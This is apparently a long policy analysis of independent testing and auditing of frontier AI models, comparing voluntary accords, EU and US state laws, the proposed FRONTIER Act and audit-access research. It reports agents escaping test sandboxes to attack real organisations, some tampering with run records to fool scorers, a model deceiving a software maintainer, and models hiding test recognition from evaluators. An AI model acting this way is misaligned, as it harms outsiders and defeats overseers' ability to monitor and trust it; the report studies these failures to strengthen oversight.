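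A second voluntary agreement followed on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The declaration was still open to new signatures, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, now including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The Paris Call places weaker obligations on developers than the accord does for outside testing. They agree to support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where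 appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company continue its current practices. Its commitments on publication are stronger than the accord's, as signatories agree to release the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. They also promise to be able to shut down models during training and internal use, and to share information about serious incidents. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak.

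### The government's own testers

The U.S. Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a public body that could check the work of private auditors. It was formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it searched its own transcripts for cheating in 2025.

In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff were answering to the White House. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISSI is an independent division of the department, but its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the same story, adds that the centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

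The administration's explanation had come out a month earlier. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information, in which a White House official pointed to coordination problems. Three senior officials from the centre were to move to the White House and report to its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had himself invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. On this account, the White House was fixing an arrangement that the department had asked for.

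That is plausible, and governments often coordinate agencies in this way. The centre was never as independent of the executive branch as a court is. Taxpayers still fund it, which gives it an important kind of independence from AI companies that an auditor hired under the accord lacks.

The White House now has a stake in the companies' promises. Kratsios attended the December meeting where the companies agreed on their deadlines. If CAISSI found that a signatory's controls did not work, its staff would be reporting the failure to an official who helps oversee the accord. This is a reason for concern, but neither news report gives an example of the White House changing or suppressing a result.

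The halt in publication is a more immediate loss, whatever caused it. Even if the centre still looks for cheating in its tests, companies and auditors outside the government can no longer learn from what it finds.

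## Laws and bills that require outside testing

Several governments have passed AI safety laws that, unlike the White House accord, carry penalties, but few of these laws require outside testing. Illinois is the only US state that requires an annual independent audit, and its requirement starts in 2028. The European Union expects outside evaluations of the most capable models, but mainly through a voluntary code with exceptions. Members of Congress have proposed a much stricter federal system, which had not become law by December 2026.

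### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks found. The article does not require anyone outside the company to take part.

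Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. In the code's chapter on safety and security, they agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The code lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a particular risk in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as an accepted reference model, or safer. The second is when an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days, finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a good deal because qualified evaluators are scarce.

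Signatories also agree to give some independent evaluators free access to the model after its release, and not to retaliate against them for publishing findings if the evaluators follow certain rules. This resembles the safe harbour Longpre proposed, but it protects only the evaluators to whom a developer gives access.

The European Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself. It may do so when the documents it requested are not enough to determine whether a developer complies, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including source code. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute have no such power. It is less clear that the AI Office could inspect a developer's sandboxes and scorers, because its power is to evaluate models.

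The duties have applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Meta must also obey the Act, but it has to show compliance in some other way and has not promised to use outside evaluators.

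### California

California's main law on frontier models, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

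The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Each new model's transparency report must also state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company could meet both requirements by stating that it used no outside evaluators.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits from 2026. According to Legal Dive, it would also have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and up to 30% for later violations. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

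On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". An organisation can charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Developers do not have to engage one of these organisations or undergo an audit to operate in California, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments.

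An earlier version of the bill gave developers a stronger reason to volunteer. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, its developer would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. That could also have encouraged companies to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it, so developers have less reason to volunteer or to look for a lenient auditor.

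The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits it covers. They cannot seek a job with a company while they are auditing it, or audit a company if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A stricter draft, also in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have made auditors wait 12 months between working for a company and auditing it, in either order.

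The registry may not cover much of the work discussed so far. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, METR's investigation at OpenAI would probably not count, because its purpose was to find out what the agents had done.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments replaced a threshold based on computing power with one of $500 million in annual revenue. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

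New York is stricter than California in some respects. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The RAISE Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by developers' fees, to enforce the law and write regulations (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). Like California, New York does not require an outside audit.

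Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Illinois thereby became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement does not apply until 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The maximum penalties match those in New York's law.

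OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A company that already plans to hire auditors under the White House accord has little reason to oppose a law that makes its competitors do the same. But a compliance audit only checks whether a company has done what it was supposed to do, and a company can comply fully with a weak safety plan.

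### The FRONTIER Act

Six members of the House of Representatives, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. OpenAI had disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack two days earlier, but the sponsors had evidently drafted most of the bill before then. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees that same day. If both chambers do not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

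The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three groups. A frontier developer has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

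Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The government would set minimum requirements for those frameworks, so a developer could not pass by promising very little. The developer could pay its auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result, and neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. This rule might exclude Accenture as Anthropic's auditor, depending on whether "financial interest" covers a joint investment programme or only ownership.

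Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures are adequate, with a report at least every six months. The verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole. METR looks closer to meeting that condition than Accenture, though a regulator might ask about the free computing credits METR accepts from developers.

Several provisions address problems METR met in its voluntary work:

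- **Access.** A developer would have to provide unredacted records, staff and systems on request. The verifier's report would have to describe any significant limits on its scope or access.
- **Control over findings.** The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. A developer could still argue with the findings, but it could not get them softened before the government saw them.
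- **Redaction.** The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. Federal officials, and state attorneys general who take part, could challenge a redaction as too broad, and a Commerce Department official would rule on it.

The last provision would have given outsiders a way to question Anthropic's redactions in METR's report on AI research. The redactions might still have remained, because the bill allows those that protect trade secrets or public safety.

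Verifiers would have a strong reason to be strict, because the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to meet the standard. The verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. However, under the bill, someone injured in a catastrophe involving a model the verifier had assessed could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence of it.

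The bill would accept safety measures if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, but it does not explain how to compare the two. A verifier who expected large medical benefits from a model could therefore approve it despite a risk that another verifier would reject.

The bill does not require any of these assessments before a release. Instead, it lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The first verifier assessments could be more than a year away, because the government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have another year after it licensed the first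 available verifier.

According to the same summary, the bill would also stop states from imposing their own requirements on AI developers for audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. This clause targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois. If the bill became law early in 2027, its annual audits could begin at about the same time as the Illinois audits they would replace. The largest developers would face much closer inspection than under any state law, but states could no longer set stricter rules for frontier models if the federal system worked badly.

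### Other proposals

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia announced the Secure AI Development Act in July 2026. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* that the act would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment but make incident reporting voluntary. California and New York require incident reports but no outside tests.

Executive Order 14409 already provides for federal review of AI models before release, but developers choose whether to take part. In a letter announced in August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it judges a model's national security risk. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) calls the standards opaque and the administration's responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI "haphazard".

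On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, one senator's objection blocked an attempt to pass a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. The Senate can pass a bill without a recorded vote only if no senator objects, so the outcome shows little about how many senators supported the bill.

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites people who considered another Senate proposal, from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune, the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. The senators were still working on it in September.

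Australia has also proposed independent evaluations. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) mentions a breach of Australian government websites by OpenAI agents among the events that have led to calls for better independent oversight.

### The main measures compared

The table compares the four laws with the FRONTIER Act, as they stood in December 2026.

| Question | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Safety Measures Act | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
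|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | In House committees |
| Which developers? | Makers of models with systemic risk | Makers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers; audits above $500 million in revenue | Makers of models above 10^26 operations, in three groups |
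| Who tests or audits? | Developer, plus outside evaluators under the code; AI Office if needed | Developer; no outside audit required | No outside audit required | Independent auditor | Independent auditor; also a licensed verifier for the largest |
| Before or after release? | Both | Developer reports its risk assessments by release | No outside audit required | Every year | Audit every year; verifier's report at least every six months |
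| Who pays? | Not specified | No outside audit required | No outside audit required | Developer hires the auditor | Developer hires both; an auditor's pay cannot depend on the result |
| What is published? | Summaries of safety framework and model reports, where needed | Safety framework and transparency reports | Safety framework and transparency reports | Safety framework and transparency reports | The same, plus redacted audit and verifier reports |
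| Which incidents, and how fast? | Serious incidents; 2 to 15 days under the code | Critical safety incidents; 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Critical safety incidents; 72 hours | Safety incidents | Critical safety incidents; 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

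For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, far more than a single state penalty. Penalties for a continuing violation of the FRONTIER Act would take 600 days to reach that amount.

### Would developers have to report a failed internal test?

An incident can be reportable in California even if the developer has never released the model. SB 53 covers any model trained with enough computing power, and the state's report form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. New York's form includes the same question, according to IRMI. However, an incident that causes too little harm does not have to be reported.

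The California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The July attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, and no one has reported damage close to $1 billion.

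The fourth kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. Some agents tampered with records of their runs, apparently to fool the scorer. A prosecutor would have to argue that this amounted to deceiving OpenAI and that it made a catastrophe materially more likely.

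Goyal and colleagues conclude that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53. That seems right, though the fourth category leaves some room for argument. The supply-chain attack in the British test even more clearly did not trigger it, because Claude Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer and the law counts only deception of the model's developer.

New York's 72-hour deadline would not help if the incident fell outside the law's definition. New York's amended law closely follows California's, so it probably has the same gap. The voluntary practices US agencies published in October are broader, because an agent's break-in can count as an incident even if no one is hurt.

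Whether the EU's AI Act applies depends partly on which model was involved. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so that model probably falls outside the Act. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other agents, was already public, so the exclusion is a much weaker defence for that model. The Act does cover tests in real-world conditions, but that coverage is meant for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, and an agent's unplanned escape fits that description poorly.

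Under the Act, serious incidents include serious harm to health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that fits the Hugging Face attack better than California's categories do.

The FRONTIER Act would come closest to covering these failures. It copies much of California's definition but drops the injury requirement, so any "loss of control" of a frontier model would count. The bill does not define that phrase. Agents that spend days breaking into another company's servers would presumably qualify, but a developer might argue that it had not lost control of a model it could still shut down.

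The meaning of "loss of control" matters most for early warnings. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained unauthorised access to its package service. If this counted as loss of control, a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began. The government could then have ordered an extra assessment, though it probably would not have finished before the intrusion. The deadline runs from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so OpenAI could also have argued that the deadline had not started because the access looked like an ordinary security fault.

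A reporting deadline doesn't help with incidents that nobody notices. Anthropic's model broke into an outside organisation in January, and the company found out in August. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would have required a report before then. A short deadline may even give a careless developer a reason not to look for incidents, unless auditors also check that the developer monitors its tests.

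The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents, but not outside testers such as Irregular or Britain's AI Security Institute. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July about the break-in during its test. If the case qualified, the bill would have given OpenAI until 1 August to report it, three days before OpenAI disclosed it. Irregular and the institute could still report incidents voluntarily, because the bill, like SB 53, lets members of the public submit them.

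These reports go to governments, and the reporting rules in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't require a developer to warn the organisation its model attacked. The public may not learn much either. California will publish its first summary of incidents in 2027, but Johnson (2025) reports that it will be anonymised and will not identify the models involved. The federal summaries would also be anonymous. Google could therefore have reported Gemini's break-ins on time and still kept them from the public for seven weeks.

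None of these measures makes a validity failure a reportable incident. If a broken task made a model look less capable of hacking than it was, the developer could publish the wrong score in its transparency report. California bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. An auditor might catch the error, but one who checks only whether the company followed its own framework has little reason to examine the scorer unless the company promised sound tests in that framework.

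## The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but the White House accord does not specify how thorough an audit must be. The most detailed answer, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), dates from January, before any of the year's incidents became public. It describes how outsiders could check the safety and security of the leading AI developers. Several of its 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could do this auditing, so they have a professional stake in the idea.

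### What an audit would examine

Under this proposal, an auditor verifies a developer's claims about its safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". If a developer claims that its hacking tests run offline, for example, the auditor checks whether they do and whether running them offline is enough to protect outsiders. Auditors need standards because a company's own promises may be weak, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on detailed standards.

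The audit covers misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It examines the whole company, including its unreleased models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because unexplained computing use may point to an undisclosed training run. Staff interviews can show whether people follow the written procedures.

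Brundage and colleagues want this breadth to prevent what they call an abstraction error, where an auditor wrongly applies an accurate finding about one part of a company to the whole company. An auditor might test the public version of a model thoroughly and miss a riskier version that only employees use. An audit of only OpenAI's public products would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A finding can also go out of date when the company gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter.

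### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits, and at each higher level the auditor relies less on the company's word. The researchers call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
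| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, details of past incidents, wider interviews | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
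| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. When the proposal was written, AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-4 is meant for situations such as an agreement between the US and China, in which each side assumes that the other will cheat if it can.

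AAL-1 would probably not have prevented the incidents of 2026, because the auditor largely accepts the company's description of its own processes. An AAL-2 auditor at OpenAI in early July could have read the records of the June alert and asked why staff had let the test continue. The cost estimates may be low, though, because METR used about $400,000 of model credits in six days at OpenAI, which is within the range for a whole AAL-1 audit.

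### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

At AAL-1 and AAL-2, a developer may pay its own auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Audit firms should avoid relying on one client for a large share of their income. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers. The lead auditor may not directly own shares in the developer, and people who move between auditors and developers should observe a cooling-off period.

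The auditor chooses the methods and can widen the scope when a new problem appears. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. The company's board and relevant executives receive the full report. The company can publish a summary with a statement from the auditor that it is fair, and an arbitrator settles disputes over redactions. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor keeps a record of its comments. That record would have shown readers what OpenAI asked METR to change.

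Several of these rules would bring audits closer to lab-neutral evaluation. Every developer would sign a contract with standard terms, and auditors would follow a common process. A non-profit body with government-approved standards would accredit auditors, inspect their work and expel bad ones. It would resemble the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the Enron scandal. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must also pay the auditor.

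But the developer would remain the client at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the only levels that Brundage and colleagues recommend for now. Auditors would also judge each company partly against its own policies and could choose different tests, so their results would not be lab-neutral.

The rules draw on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations whose founding members include METR. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 has large loopholes. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard cannot stop an evaluator from worrying about future access. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods that would partly close the employment gap. They acknowledge the problem of future access, which is harder to fix as long as access is voluntary.

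The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a stricter rule on business ties: organisations that place evaluators inside a company should have no other significant commercial business with it. Accenture seems to fail this condition because it is a major customer of Anthropic.

Developers can still choose good auditors. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers the assessors credible but objects that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. OpenAI could retreat from that promise because it decides both which assessors get access and what they can see.

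The main alternatives are for a public body to assign auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers, or for a government institute to do the testing.

| | Developer chooses and pays | Public body assigns, levy pays | Government institute tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can replace the auditor? | The developer | The public body | The government |
| Main advantage | Needs no new law | A harsh report does not cost the auditor a client | Can use secret national-security information |
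| Main weakness | Rewards lenient auditors | Little evidence from other industries on how well it works | Hiring is difficult, and politicians may interfere |

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for clients may become rubber stamps, as they say happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. They do not choose a payment model, but they think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. An insurer that covers a developer's losses has a good reason to want an accurate audit.

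A levy would be cheap for the largest companies. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million audit is 0.005% of revenue. Recruiting enough auditors is probably harder than funding them, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations and government institutes have only a few hundred people working on frontier AI.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They oppose relying mainly on government institutes, which struggle to hire experts and keep pace with the industry, and they don't want to concentrate power over AI in the state. Recent events partly support both concerns. The US testing centre is tiny and its staff now report to the White House, while Britain's much better-funded institute let agents act against real people during its own test.

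Having a public body assign the auditor seems the best of the three options for independence, because the developer would no longer control the auditor's selection or pay. It would do little to improve access unless the law also required developers to open their records. Without that requirement, an auditor the company did not choose might get less cooperation than one it did.

### Queries and model internals

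An auditor with query-only, or black-box, access sends inputs to a model and reads its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also see the model's weights and its internal activity as it produces an answer. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include the probabilities that the model assigns to possible words. Laws and codes rarely specify which kind an auditor should get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

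Auditors cannot answer some questions just by querying a model. If a model behaves well throughout a test and never mentions being tested, it may be well behaved, or it may have recognised the test and kept quiet. Its answers are identical in both cases, but an auditor with white-box access can also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. Apollo Research (2026) argues for deeper access for this reason. The method is still unreliable, as Anthropic found when it looked for unspoken doubts in Claude Mythos 5.

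Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, but a team limited to queries did not. The training data may have helped as much as the weights, so this result doesn't show the value of model internals alone.

Goyal and colleagues measured that value directly. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied three resources: how much of the model a probe could see, how much query data it had, and how large it was, as a proxy for computing power. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

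In one task, the probe estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. Extra access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough to use them. This makes sense because the gap between the groups is calculated from the classifier's answers, which any auditor can see.

In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the classifier's real answer with its answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes with access to only the final answers scored about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Full access raised the score by about 0.19 on average.

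The last task was to detect lies told by four language models. With access to one internal layer and only 100 transcripts, the probes scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 when they had 3,000 transcripts but no access to internal layers. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, they scored 0.98. Access to more layers added almost nothing on average.

However, the probes were trained on only one kind of lie. On other kinds, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data, and on one kind the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. An auditor can't know in advance what form deception will take in a new model, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to how well the probes would work in an audit.

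Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. A developer that refuses to reveal a model's internals could sometimes offer more queries instead, but not when the audit must determine whether the model's answers are genuine.

The experiment depends on conditions that a real audit lacks. The researchers already knew the right answers and used them to train the probes, and the classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs. A better method might also achieve more with the same resources. The most important limit for the failures of 2026 is that the experiment covers only access to models. Even with full access to Claude Mythos 5, an auditor would have needed the network settings to establish that its test environment was connected to the internet.

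### From access to evidence

The Washington think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) soon after the leading companies promised to let evaluators in. The paper raises the concern that an auditor can see a great deal and still prove very little, and asks how to ensure that the results are useful. METR's investigators had this problem at OpenAI, where they misread a key name in the agents' messages until their third visit.

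Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that access may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. This gives an audit a clear end point, because a claim such as "our monitors cover every hacking test" is either true or false.

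Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. If a developer claims that its model cannot carry out serious attacks, a low score on a hacking benchmark supports the claim only if the tasks were solvable and the model had enough time and suitable tools. OpenAI also wants reports to state the claim and the evidence that the result is valid, including how the evaluators checked for reward hacking. Most of that evidence has to come from the test environment.

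### Inspecting the test environment before a run

None of the eight design principles in Brundage and colleagues' proposal requires an auditor to inspect a test environment before a run. Under the proposal, auditors would check that tests measure what they are supposed to measure, and would review major events such as training runs, releases and serious incidents. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's tests, which could expose a faulty scorer, but only after the company had run them. An AAL-3 auditor could examine any system, including a sandbox, but would have no specific duty to do so. The proposal also calls for "secure evaluation environments", but these are meant to protect the company's secrets and keep the auditor's tests private, not to protect outsiders from an agent.

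Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for earlier inspection by evaluators who work inside the company, because testing a finished model can come too late. These evaluators could inspect the company's test environments, but only if that is part of their job.

Inspecting the environment is also more efficient than sampling transcripts. Anthropic's first search found six break-ins among 141,006 runs. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing at least one. A single attempt to reach the internet from inside the sandbox could have revealed the open connection.

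The failures of 2026 suggest what an inspection should include.

| Question | Check | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent solve the task? | Run a known solution under the agent's own instructions and network rules | Impossible tasks in ExploitGym; wrong prompts in the British test |
| What can the agent reach? | Try to connect to outside systems, directly and through shared services, and compare the result with a separate traffic record | Irregular's open connection; OpenAI's package service |
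| Is the target fictional? | Search for real organisations and websites with the same name | Attacks on a real company with a fictional company's name |
| Does the scorer work? | Submit a correct answer, a wrong one and an empty one | Scorers that reject good work or accept none |
| Can the agent stop or ask for help? | Use the quit command and see how the harness answers a request for permission | The broken quit command in January; automatic replies that agents took as approval |
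| Will anyone intervene? | Trigger a harmless alert and time the response | OpenAI's decision in June to let the run continue |

Some hacking tasks have no known solution, so they would fail the first check. Testers who want to keep them could apply time limits and stricter network rules.

An outside auditor could not do all these checks before every run, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for ExploitGym alone. The developer or its contractor would have to automate most of the checks. The auditor could then plant a fault, such as an open connection or a missing flag, and see whether the automated checks stop the run. Financial auditors similarly test a company's internal controls instead of examining every payment.

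The checks also need to be repeated when the test environment changes. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit finding should expire when the conditions behind it change, and the same rule would suit test environments. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July and restarted its hacking tests, an agent used the service to reach a public website within about a day. A new connection test before the restart might have found that route first.

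Even a thorough inspection can miss an unknown software flaw, and a working environment can break during a run, as happened in two of Anthropic's incidents. The harness should therefore keep checking that the target is available and pause the agent when it isn't.

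## Should independent testing be compulsory?

Two senior British officials disagreed publicly about this question in December 2026. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), proposed making independent evaluation an established requirement for advanced AI, and compared this with aviation and medicines. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring this, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

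Most Americans seem closer to Metreweli's view. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% favoured compulsory "independent safety standards" for AI developers, even if development slowed. The poll leaves open what the law should require, which could be as little as a yearly check of a company's records or as much as a passing test result before release. A good objection to one may not apply to the other.

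### What voluntary testing leaves to the developer

Developers judge whether their own models are safe while competing to release them first. Tech Policy Press' *The White House wants to vet AI models* argues that these pressures make truly independent testing inside a company unlikely, however good its researchers are. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of other industries. The usual reply is that a developer knows its systems best and has a reputation to lose, and Anthropic did publish unflattering findings about its own models without being legally required to. But a developer bears nearly all the losses from a delayed release and only part of the harm when its agent attacks a stranger.

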